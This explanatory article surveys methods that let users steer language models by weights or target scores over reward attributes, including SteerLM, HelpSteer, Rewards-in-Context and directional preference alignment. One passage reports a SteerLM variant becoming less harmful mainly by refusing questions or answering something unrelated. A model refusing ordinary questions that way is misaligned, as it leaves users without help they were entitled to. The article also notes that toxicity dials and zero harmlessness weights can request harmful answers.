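# Language models with user-chosen weights over reward attributes as a way to serve plural values

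## From one averaged reward to adjustable weights

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it further so that people will like its answers. But people asking the same question about inflation may want different answers, one a two-sentence summary and another a worked example, and the usual training has to settle on one way of answering both.

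Some researchers build models that receive, along with the question, a short list of numbers setting how much each attribute of the answer should count. An attribute is any property that developers score separately, such as helpfulness, brevity or harmlessness. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the numbers into the prompt as ordinary text, for instance "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." If the training has worked, the same model gives a different answer when the percentages change.

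### How a single score settles on the majority

The standard way to train a language model on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow questions. They then collect people's choices between answers to the same prompt and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model the policy here, meaning a rule that turns a prompt into a response.

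The usual reward model gives each answer one number. It gets from choices to numbers through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(a person prefers the first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises a response's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, so it treats disagreement between people the same way as one person's indecision.

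Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines that 60% of raters prefer direct responses and 40% prefer careful caveats. Fitted to that one comparison, the formula gives directness a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. It would give the same lead if every rater chose directness 60% of the time. The third step pushes the policy towards the higher score. Developers limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, but it still moves towards directness for everyone, including the 40% who prefer caveats. Gârbacea adds that a person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once, in which case the model doesn't match their preferences on any of the three.

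Disagreement of this kind is common. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an early assistant model, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). To save money, only one contractor judged most comparisons, so the data rarely recorded their disagreements. The paper acknowledged that no training could match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups.

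*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) motivates adjustable weights with an example in which three users compare two answers, one wordier than the other. Two users prefer the wordier answer, while the third likes concise answers and prefers the shorter one. A single reward model learns the majority's ordering, so the third user gets the long answer. Wang and colleagues connect this to the Condorcet paradox, though that name normally refers to majority preferences that form a cycle, and in this example the third user is outvoted.

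Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to mixed raters ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the probability that it beats another answer, averaged over the alternatives. This rule reflects how often people prefer an answer but largely misses how much they care, so the result is only loosely the "average preference" people often call it. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. In an invented case where 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points, mentioning it is worth 3.2 points per user on average but loses the vote 80 to 20.

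Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned ranking does match the true average when disagreement amounts to similar random noise around every answer. But they prove that in general no algorithm can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so fitting the same comparisons better won't solve the problem.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say that RLHF builds a reward for a "mythical user", and they measure how much average satisfaction can be lost as a result. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the method delivers, in the worst case. Their bounds depend on β, which is larger when people's choices track their real interests more closely. If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. RLHF's worst-case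 distortion is at least about β, and it grows exponentially in β when developers keep the policy near its starting point. These worst cases are populations that theorists construct to be difficult, so the bounds don't show how far ordinary assistants fall short. They do rule out defending RLHF on the ground that it at least maximizes average satisfaction.

This applies to only part of how developers train current models. Lambert separates preference training, which mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Those tasks don't require averaging people's opinions, because developers can check directly whether, for example, a program passes its tests.

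### Scores, weights and sums

The alternative is to stop collapsing everything into one number so early. A reward model can output a reward vector, which is a list of scores with one score per attribute. The preference vector is a matching list of weights. Multiply each score by its weight, add up the results, and you have the weighted sum, which the technical literature calls linear scalarization:

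R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

Two people can agree on every answer's scores and still want different answers, because each person chooses how much weight to give each attribute.

In a constructed example, three answers to the same question have scores out of ten for helpfulness and brevity. A is thorough and long (9, 2), B is in between (7, 6), and C is a one-liner (3, 9).

| Weights (helpfulness, brevity) | A = (9, 2) | B = (7, 6) | C = (3, 9) | Highest |
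|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 7.2 + 0.4 = **7.6** | 5.6 + 1.2 = 6.8 | 2.4 + 1.8 = 4.2 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 + 1.0 = 5.5 | 3.5 + 3.0 = **6.5** | 1.5 + 4.5 = 6.0 | B |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4 | 1.4 + 4.8 = 6.2 | 0.6 + 7.2 = **7.8** | C |

A wins when helpfulness has more than two thirds of the weight, C wins when it has less than three sevenths, and B wins in between. Lowering the helpfulness weight from 0.8 to 0.7 therefore leaves A as the answer, but lowering it further to 0.6 changes the answer to B.

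Suppose the three rows are three people and the developer trains one ordinary reward model on their choices. Across all their pairwise comparisons, B gets four votes, C three and A two, so the model ranks B first for everybody. That's a decent compromise, but by their own scores, B is 0.8 points below the first person's favorite and 1.6 points below the third person's.

The weights reflect the relative importance of each attribute only if the scores share a scale. If brevity scores had ranged from 0 to 100, with the same answers scoring 20, 60 and 90, the person with weights (0.8, 0.2) would have received C, the least helpful of the three.

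The Pareto front is the set of achievable trade-offs in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. A, B and C all lie on it. An answer D at (6, 5) would not, because B beats it on both attributes, and no positive weights would ever select it. An answer E at (5, 7) is more awkward. None of the others beats it on both attributes, so it lies on the front, but no weights select it either: B outscores it whenever helpfulness has more than a third of the weight, and C outscores it whenever helpfulness has less than half. Wang and colleagues claim only that trying all the weights covers "a significant area" of the front, and the caution is warranted. (For a whole policy, the front concerns average scores over many prompts. A model that alternates between B and C averages (5, 7.5) and so outdoes E on paper, though no user then gets the in-between answer.)

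A language model has to write an answer, which is harder than choosing among three finished ones. Developers therefore want a weight-conditioned policy, a single model that receives the preference vector as an input and adapts its response to it. Training a separate model for every preference vector would work in principle, but Lee and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive. Wang and colleagues train a single model on those of its own answers that score best under many weights.

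### Shares and directions

Lee and colleagues use weights that are never negative and always sum to one, so raising the weight on harmlessness means lowering another, such as the weight on helpfulness. A weight can be zero, but the model is then not rewarded for improving that attribute, even where it could do so without making the others worse.

Wang and colleagues instead treat a preference as a direction, represented by a unit vector of weights. The squares of the weights sum to one, and individual weights may be negative. One of their examples is (0.8, −0.6) for helpfulness and verbosity, which penalizes verbosity. With hypothetical scores out of 100, a long answer with helpfulness 70 and verbosity 60 gets a reward of 56 − 36 = 20, while a shorter one with helpfulness 60 and verbosity 30 gets a higher reward of 48 − 18 = 30.

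Whether the weights or their squares must sum to one matters less than whether weights can be negative. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which answer ranks first, so (0.5, 0.5) and (0.71, 0.71) express the same preference. But if weights can't be negative, users can't ask for less of an attribute unless the developer reverses it, as in the three-answer example, which scores brevity instead of verbosity.

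Some systems use the same weighted sum but learn the weights instead of asking users to set them. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies models that learn a weight vector for each user from that user's past choices and apply it to features shared by all users. These features are learned in training and need not correspond to any named attribute. Kang describes the evidence for such methods as mixed, with some studies reporting gains over ordinary training and others finding that ordinary training often matches or beats personalization. The users may partly explain this, because Kang proves that these methods reach the fastest learning rates only if users collectively differ along every hidden direction that could change which answer is best. A particular personalized method can therefore fail to help even when averaging is a real problem. Having people state their weights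 avoids the need to infer them from sparse data, but it requires their input.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Serving people with different values could mean several things, and adjustable weights are an attempt at one of them. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for "pluralistic alignment", defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. The question of whether it is wrong to eat meat illustrates how they differ.

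An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers, either separately or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. On meat, the model would lay out the main positions. This suits advice, but somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

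Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to faithfully reflect whichever value or perspective someone requests. For example, it can answer a question about eating meat as a utilitarian would, if asked to. The obvious use is customization. Someone must still decide which perspectives are off limits, and a broad label such as a nationality can stereotype the people it describes.

Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer as often as a chosen reference population does. If 70% of that population thinks eating meat is fine, about 70% of the model's answers should agree. Researchers who use models to pilot surveys want this property. For a general assistant, it is harder to say whose distribution should count, and the model would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

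Adjustable weights are a form of steerable pluralism. A weight-conditioned model need not show anyone the range of reasonable views, and its answers need not match the spread of opinion in any population. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the reward as a function of the prompt, the response and the user. It divides training methods into those that store separate parameters for each user and those that build a single steerable model. Weight-conditioned policies belong to the second group, which avoids the per-user storage but depends on users supplying something to steer by.

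Sorensen and colleagues also define steerability for trade-offs, with weighted sums as one example, though they note that many philosophers deny that anyone can trade one value off against another. A model is steerable if, given your weights, it scores at least as well on your weighted sum as it would have given anyone else's. This condition alone is too easy to meet. A model that ignored the weights and returned B to all three people in the constructed example would satisfy it, because its score on each person's weighted sum would be the same whatever weights it received. The benchmark they sketch therefore adds up the model's scores for each set of weights. Always returning B scores 6.8 + 6.5 + 6.2 = 19.5, while following the weights scores 7.6 + 6.5 + 7.8 = 21.9.

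## Asking for target scores: SteerLM and its successors

With a preference vector, a user states how much each attribute matters. With a target-conditioned model, the user instead states what score the answer should have on each attribute, for instance high humor and no toxicity, and the model receives these scores as input. Later papers usually compare against the version introduced in *SteerLM* by Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023), who wanted something simpler than RLHF. Their method trains the model only to predict text that has the scores written into it, without reinforcement learning.

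### Four training steps

Dong and colleagues first trained an attribute prediction model, which does the job of a reward model but gives several scores instead of one. Their data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. They kept seven of its thirteen attributes (leaving out some, such as hate speech, that they always wanted switched off) and rescaled the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. A rated answer then carries a line that begins like this:

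`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0`

The line continues in the same way with violence, helpfulness and inappropriateness. The attribute prediction model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and generates the string.

The second step uses this model to relabel whole datasets. One was HH-RLHF, a set of about 349,000 conversations that had no attribute ratings. Another was Open Assistant itself, where predicted scores replaced the human ones. Some volunteers had rated more strictly than others, and the predictions even this out, though they presumably also even out real differences of opinion about what is funny.

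In the third step, a fresh copy of the base model learns to write the response when given the prompt and the attribute string. If x is the prompt, v the string and y the response, made up of text pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimizes

L = −E Σₜ log P(yₜ | v, x, y₍<ₜ₎).

The loss trains the model to make each token of the recorded response as probable as possible, given the prompt, the scores and the preceding tokens. Bad answers are useful here because the model can learn from an answer labelled `quality:1` what to avoid when someone asks for `quality:9`. But the loss only rewards imitation of recorded answers, and doesn't measure whether a newly written answer matches the requested scores.

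The last step, bootstrapping, partly achieves that. Dong and colleagues listed every combination of scores in the training data that had a quality score of 9, drew combinations at random, and had the model write several responses to each training prompt. The attribute prediction model scored these responses. They then fine-tuned the model again, labeling each response with the scores it received rather than the scores requested. If the model was asked for a humor score of 9 and its response scored 4, the new training example was labeled 4.

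### What the 2023 tests measured

SteerLM's main results came from the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 varied questions. With GPT-4 as the judge, a SteerLM model with 43 billion parameters earned 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total score. Twelve volunteers also ranked answers without knowing which model wrote them. Dong and colleagues converted the rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and SteerLM got 1040, ahead of ChatGPT 3.5 at 981 and the open model Guanaco 65B at 977. Its lead over ChatGPT corresponds to winning about 59% of the time. But the 95% intervals overlap heavily (951 to 1126 for SteerLM, 897 to 1070 for ChatGPT), so the human test is only weak evidence that people preferred SteerLM. SteerLM's answers were also 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and both human and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers.

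Dong and colleagues also added their ingredients one at a time, again measuring against ChatGPT 3.5:

| Training | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant, no attribute labels | 79.7% |
| + human attribute labels | 96.2% |
| + fine-tuning on the 3,400 highest-quality samples | 98.1% |
| + predicted labels in place of human ones | 102.7% |
| + HH-RLHF and a small self-identification dataset | 103.7% |
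| + bootstrapping | 104.2% |

The labels account for most of the improvement (16.5 points), and bootstrapping adds half a point. Dong and colleagues credit the quality label most, which makes sense because it separates good training answers from bad ones and lets the user ask for good ones. This benefit is real but has little to do with serving different people. Every score above comes from a single setting, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0.

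Dong and colleagues tested the toxicity setting on 100 conversations from the most harmful category of a red-teaming dataset, in which people try to provoke bad behavior. Their model answered the opening turns at four toxicity settings, and they scored the answers with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The average score was 0.063 at setting 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066. Toxicity rose with each setting and was about 65% higher at the top than at the bottom, but that is a rise of only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more than half of it came between settings 0 and 3. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) count a text as toxic on this classifier only if it scores above 0.5. A few answers at setting 9 could have been very toxic, but with an average of 0.104, most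 must have been mild.

The evidence on humor comes from two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one at humor 9, but at 6 or below it said it didn't know any. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at settings 0 to 3, added a cheeky reminder to brush your teeth at 6, and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9. These changes are large and affect more than humor. Saying it doesn't know any jokes is unhelpful (and, for this model, false), and the flirtatious reply gives no advice about how to spend a day.

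### HelpSteer and more useful dials

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings for attributes more widely useful than humor and toxicity: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 200 US-based annotators rated 37,120 responses on each attribute from 0 to 4. On MT Bench, a set of two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades, a SteerLM model trained with these ratings scored 7.54 out of 10. The same base model trained without attribute labels scored 6.29, and an RLHF model scored 7.21 with five times the computing. The team dropped bootstrapping because it improved results so little.

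The two dials they tested behaved very differently. Turning up verbosity raised the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, which any reader would notice. Turning up complexity raised the reading level from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1, and few readers would notice half a grade. (The reading-level formula measures the length of words and sentences, so it may miss some of the change. The paper's more complex answer to "What is gravity?" brings in the curvature of spacetime.)

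Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected more reliable ratings for HelpSteer's successor, *HelpSteer2*. They had at least three people rate every response, kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped responses whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. This removed about half of all annotations. Agreement between the remaining ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity. A model can't match a requested complexity score very precisely if raters disagree about what each score means.

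The filtering also matters for plural values because it removes much of the disagreement between raters, whatever its source. *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that some of this disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from mistakes. Users can still choose how helpful a response should be, but helpfulness is already defined by an average of what American raters agreed was helpful.

### Requests that no answer can meet

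A user can type any combination of scores, including some that no answer could achieve. Wang and colleagues, whose work on preferences as directions the previous section described, call this the feasibility problem. In their example, a user wants a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. It may be impossible to summarize the play that helpfully in so few words, and they argue that the model's output is then uncontrolled.

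They formally define a request as infeasible if its scores never occur with that prompt in the training data. This includes both scores that no answer could have and scores that an answer could have but that are missing from the data. A model might handle the second kind by generalizing from other prompts. SteerLM's bootstrapping avoids some infeasible requests by using only combinations of scores that occur somewhere in the data, but a combination that suits one prompt can still be impossible for another. Some combinations are also rare across all prompts. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so a model has very few examples of helpful answers full of errors, which someone might want for a quiz about spotting mistakes.

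Weights avoid the problem of requesting scores that no available answer has. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C score (9, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 9) for helpfulness and brevity. None of them matches a request for (9, 9), but any choice of weights selects the available answer with the highest weighted sum.

But targets can select answers on the Pareto front that no weights can, such as answer E at (5, 7). A user who asks for (5, 7) gets E, provided the model produces the requested scores. However, a user who asks for (6, 5) gets answer D, even though B is better on both attributes. Users choosing targets have to know roughly what is achievable, or they will ask for too much or settle for too little.

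Wang and colleagues compared their method with a SteerLM model trained on the same data. They gave SteerLM five verbosity targets, each paired with the highest helpfulness found in the data at that verbosity. Their own model achieved better trade-offs, though it had trained on answers selected by the same reward model that graded the test. The result counts against SteerLM as a way of getting good combinations, but it is weaker evidence about infeasible requests, because the test didn't separate them from feasible ones. The claim that impossible requests produce uncontrolled answers is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than measurement.

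### SteerLM 2.0

The SteerLM developers identified a related weakness themselves. According to *HelpSteer2*, the original training doesn't explicitly make responses match the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0, which the same paper introduced, adds a training stage meant to do so. It starts from Bayes' rule:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x).

Here a stands for the requested scores. The first factor on the right is the probability that response y would receive those scores, and the second is the probability that an ordinary model would write y. An ideal target-conditioned model would therefore favor natural responses that are likely to receive the requested scores.

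The reward model gives a single number per attribute, so the developers used a Beta distribution to convert each number into a probability for every score level. They then had the original SteerLM model write ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Each response gets a weight w, its probability under the ideal formula divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. A second weight, b, is calculated the same way, but with the model in training in place of the ideal formula. Both sets of weights are rescaled to sum to one for each prompt. Training then raises or lowers each response's probability according to w − b.

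Suppose the model has written three responses, all equally natural, and their chances of receiving the requested scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Those are the values of w. At the start b is one third for each, so the differences w − b are about +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23, and training pushes the model towards the first response and away from the third. Because the weights always sum to one, the best of the three gains even when all are poor matches. In principle this handles infeasible requests sensibly, since the model learns to get as close as it can.

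It is hard to tell from the results whether it works that way in practice. On MT Bench the original method scored 8.17, and two rounds of SteerLM 2.0 raised this to 8.24 and then 8.28. But a truthfulness score stayed at 0.59, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, which also uses an AI judge, fell from 31.1% to 29.9%, within the margin of error. More importantly, the developers trained for only one set of requested scores, with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. They say that in theory one should sample many combinations, but they aimed for good answers at a default setting. They didn't report how closely responses matched the requested scores, although SteerLM 2.0 was meant to improve that match.

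The meaning of a target score also depends on the training data, so a user's preferred setting may not suit the next version of the model. In the first HelpSteer work, the developers set complexity and verbosity to 4 by default. They later found that 2 gave better answers, because responses in the new dataset were about three times as long.

### Turning weights into targets

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lets users state weights and automatically converts them into target scores. Its training resembles SteerLM's third step. Existing reward models score every response in a dataset, the scores go into the prompt, and the model learns to write the response that received those scores. The scores are decimals instead of SteerLM's whole numbers from 0 to 9, which Yang and colleagues expect to help the model aim for scores higher than any it saw in training.

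They also handle the second round differently. Few responses in an ordinary dataset lie near the Pareto front, so they generate more that do. They request the maximum score on every attribute but one, set a random target for that one, and score the model's responses. Then they discard any response that fails to reach the top 30% on at least one attribute.

The conversion from weights to targets matters more than one might expect. The obvious rule is linear: a weight of 0.5 requests the midpoint of the attribute's range. With equal weights on two attributes, though, this requests a mediocre answer on both. Yang and colleagues derived other rules by asking which targets would maximize the weighted sum under an assumed limit on how high all the scores can go together. A parameter p sets the shape of that limit. With p = 2 the rule divides the weights by the square root of the sum of their squares,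 and with p = ∞ it requests the maximum for any attribute whose weight is at least average. If scores run from 0 to 10, the three rules give these targets:

| Weights | Linear | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (5, 5) | (7.1, 7.1) | (10, 10) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (8, 2) | (9.7, 2.4) | (10, 4) |
| (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

If two attributes conflict, no answer can score (10, 10), so the last rule sets infeasible targets by design. In the experiments it still beat the linear rule and did about as well as the p = 2 rule. This suggests that asking for too much isn't always harmful, at least when training included many overambitious targets.

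The bottom row is more worrying. A weight of zero means indifference in a weighted sum, but all three conversion rules turn it into a request for the lowest score in the data. A user who puts all the weight on helpfulness and none on harmlessness has unknowingly asked for the most harmful kind of answer in the data.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with pairs of attributes such as harmlessness and helpfulness. It produced better trade-offs than a separate reinforcement-learning run for each of five weightings, and used 153 GPU hours compared with 1,477. The reward models that labelled the training data also graded the results, so the test doesn't show whether people would notice the gains.

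### An outside comparison

Abadal Lloret and colleagues, at ETH Zürich and IBM, tested whether words make better targets than numbers. They had GPT-3.5 sort a small model's answers into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". They then trained one copy of the model with these phrases in the prompt and another, their SteerLM variant, with number strings such as `harmful:0,helpful:2` that stood for the same categories.

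The phrases worked better, increasing the number of harmless and very helpful answers by 49% and halving the number of harmful ones. The SteerLM variant also became less harmful, but it did so by refusing questions or answering something unrelated, which made it less helpful. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a reference model, also became very large, which often indicates broken language. In one sample, the variant responds to a question about a shampoo prank by saying three times that the user's sister is not a person living in the world.

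The perplexity result needs some care, because the answers human raters preferred in the original dataset also had a very high perplexity, around 190. The comparison also used a variant of SteerLM that differed from NVIDIA's. It had 2.8 billion parameters instead of 43 billion, no trained attribute prediction model, and twenty rounds of training on its own output instead of one long round on existing conversations. Neither this variant nor the version with phrases had a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The experiment therefore isn't strong evidence that the original SteerLM breaks down, but it is decent evidence that a small model learns more from "very helpful" than from `helpful:2`, probably because it has already learned what the words mean.

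### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train models on target scores, often in altered forms. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) applies the idea to values. It trains on survey questions about how important various attitudes are. For one chosen value, the method replaces the model's usual ratings with the lowest rating, 1, and keeps its ratings for the other values unchanged. Each value gets its own small add-on to the model, so the target is fixed in training and users can't adjust it.

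*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) applies the idea to image generation. The model receives an outcome for each attribute, such as a win on beauty and a tie on matching the prompt. Supervised training on these labels, the equivalent of SteerLM's third step, wasn't enough to reach the final quality, which depended on a further stage of preference training.

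Castillo, Liu and colleagues described a related design in *Steerable by Design* (November 2026). They object to putting settings and conversation into the same stream of text, because later text can then override the settings. Their model receives its targets through a separate channel that the conversation can't alter. The targets are 844 features of the upcoming text, and each can be requested, ruled out or left open. As in SteerLM, the training labels describe what each text contained, but this model learns from them during its initial training on general text instead of during later fine-tuning. The 3-billion-parameter model kept following its settings under hostile prompts that defeated other steering methods on open models of similar size.

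## Asking for a direction: directional preference alignment

A user who sets target scores can ask for a combination that no answer achieves. Directional preference alignment (DPA) avoids this by having the user choose a direction to improve in, expressed as a unit vector of weights, v. Wang and colleagues, a different team from the Wang-led group that built HelpSteer, introduced DPA in 2024. They train a single model to write answers with the highest R, the sum of the attribute scores weighted by v.

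### Why every direction has a best answer

Every answer a model could write to a prompt can be plotted as a point on a chart, with helpfulness on one axis and verbosity on the other. If a user asks for specific scores, that point may be far from any answer, but some answer always lies furthest in whichever direction the user chooses. The same direction also works for different prompts. A user who wants help but dislikes length might get 150 words on *Romeo and Juliet* and one word on the capital of France, without having to guess which scores are possible for either question.

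Wang and colleagues call this a feasibility guarantee. It guarantees only that a best answer exists, and the model may still fail to write it. The method also misses some trade-offs because, as *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) points out, a weighted sum finds only the convex part of the Pareto front. It therefore misses answers where the front curves inward, such as E at (5, 7) in the earlier example.

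Unlike the plain sum that DPA uses, a rule called Tchebycheff scalarization can select answers in the dents. It measures how far each attribute falls short of an ideal score, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Take an ideal of (9, 9) and weights of one third for helpfulness and two thirds for brevity. E's largest weighted shortfall is then about 1.3, compared with 2 for B and C and 4.7 for A, so E wins. Training is slower with this rule because it switches abruptly from one attribute to another.

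### What a negative weight does

The table scores four constructed answers to one question. Both attributes run from 0 to 100, as they do in DPA.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | R for v = (1, 0) | R for v = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 80 | 75 | **80** | 64 − 45 = 19 |
| Page | 72 | 50 | 72 | 57.6 − 30 = 27.6 |
| Paragraph | 60 | 30 | 60 | 48 − 18 = **30** |
| Fragment | 25 | 5 | 25 | 20 − 3 = 17 |

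With v = (1, 0), verbosity has no weight and the essay scores higher. A user who is indifferent to length will usually get long answers, because helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together. To get short answers, the user has to give verbosity a negative weight.

The ratio of the two weights determines how much helpfulness each extra point of verbosity must add to keep the total reward from falling. For (0.8, −0.6), it is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 points. Expanding the fragment into a paragraph raises the reward because it adds 35 points of helpfulness for 25 of verbosity, but expanding the paragraph into a page lowers it because that adds only 12 points of helpfulness for 20 of verbosity.

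A large enough penalty on verbosity gives useless answers the highest score. At (0.5, −0.87), each point of verbosity cancels about 1.7 points of helpfulness, and the fragment scores roughly 8 points to the paragraph's 4. At (0, −1), an empty answer scores highest. Wang and colleagues rescaled every attribute to run from 0 to 100, so one step on HelpSteer's 0-to-4 verbosity scale counts as 25 points.

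### How the training works

Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model with ten outputs. Five predict human annotators' ratings of the attributes in HelpSteer, a dataset included for its verbosity ratings. The other five predict GPT-4's ratings of honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following, helpfulness and overall quality in UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. The reward model is a copy of Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, with an added layer that outputs scores. Training mainly minimizes the squared difference between these scores and the recorded ratings.

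For the policy they used rejection sampling, which is simpler and more stable than the reinforcement learning common in RLHF. A typical round has four steps:

1. Take a prompt and draw five directions at random.
2. For each direction, have the current model write sixteen answers, with the direction in its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message).
3. Score the sixteen answers, compute R for that direction, and keep only the best one.
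4. Fine-tune a model on the answers kept, each paired with its prompt and direction.

Each prompt therefore requires eighty answers and yields five training examples. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) adapted the system prompt for later tests in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*. They ask the model to maximize a "weighted rating" and give each weight as a whole number out of 100, so 0.8 becomes 80. *One Model for All* (2026) also puts the preference vector before the prompt.

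The fine-tuning in step 4 is plain imitation, as in SteerLM, but the examples contain no scores. The model learns what the weights mean because different weights come with different answers. Even if it ignored the direction at first and wrote the same mix of answers for all five directions, step 3 would still tend to keep longer answers for (1, 0) and shorter ones for (0.71, −0.71), and the next model would learn the difference. But selection can only choose among answers the model already writes. If R follows a bell curve, the best of sixteen answers lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, so one round can improve the model only by a limited amount, and Wang and colleagues ran four rounds.

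The first round was different because an ordinary fine-tuned model hasn't learned to vary its answers with a preference vector. The researchers trained a SteerLM model on half of the UltraFeedback prompts, then had it write eighty answers to each prompt in the other half, using a range of target scores. The best of these became the first training set for DPA.

After that, rounds alternated between the two halves, so that no model wrote training answers to prompts it had already trained on. Each round started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint rather than from the previous round's model. About 15% of the data in each round were original UltraFeedback answers, which helps the model keep its older skills. A round took about 60 GPU hours.

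### Preferences the developers left out

Someone has to decide which directions to draw in step 1. Formally, DPA maximizes the average of R over a probability distribution of directions, which represents the intended users' preferences. Wang and colleagues set this distribution without surveying users. They drew angles uniformly between (1, 0), which rewards only helpfulness, and (0.71, −0.71), which penalizes a point of verbosity as much as it rewards a point of helpfulness. The verbosity penalty, as a fraction of the helpfulness weight, therefore ranged from 0 to 1 and was below about 0.41 for half of the training directions.

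This range leaves out anyone who wants length for its own sake. Wang and colleagues argue that a positive weight on verbosity is unnecessary because training for helpfulness already makes answers longer. That is probably right for most people, but a student who wants every step of a proof spelled out may want more detail than raters reward. Someone listening to answers while driving might give up two points of helpfulness to reduce verbosity by one point. Both can enter the weights they want, but the model wasn't trained on those weights.

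The developers also fixed the meaning of "helpfulness" as the average of UltraFeedback's ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so no user can ask for more honesty at the expense of following instructions. They didn't use five of the reward model's ten outputs, including correctness and complexity, to choose answers. The user controls one trade-off, by choosing a direction within one eighth of a circle. Offering another trade-off would take more training. Erdogan (2026) objects in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that developers can't combine DPA's solutions by adding up changes to the model's parameters.

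Mao and colleagues tested the released model outside its training range, with positive weights on verbosity at angles from 10° to 45°. They generated five answers at the requested direction and five more at different directions within 30° of it, then used the requested weights to pick the best answer from each set. GPT-4o-mini, given the same weights, judged between the two. On UltraFeedback prompts, the answer from the nearby directions won 55.1% of the time at 10° and 69.1% at 45°. Human raters on HelpSteer2 prompts had almost no preference at 20° (50.6%) but clearly preferred the nearby-direction answer at 45° (72.1%). A user who wants very long answers might therefore do better by requesting several nearby directions and choosing among the results.

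Mao and colleagues conclude that the model is weak in directions its training didn't cover, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. At 45°, every direction within 30° also lies outside the training range. An ordinary Mistral model with no training on directions showed an even larger effect on HelpSteer2 prompts (94.3% at 45°) and hardly any on UltraFeedback (52.4%). Some of the gain may come from choosing among five varied answers instead of five similar ones. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, the DPA model's figure fell from 69.1% to 57.6%. Mao and colleagues also used the reward model's sixth output as the verbosity score, although Wang and colleagues place verbosity among the first five.

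### The 2024 results

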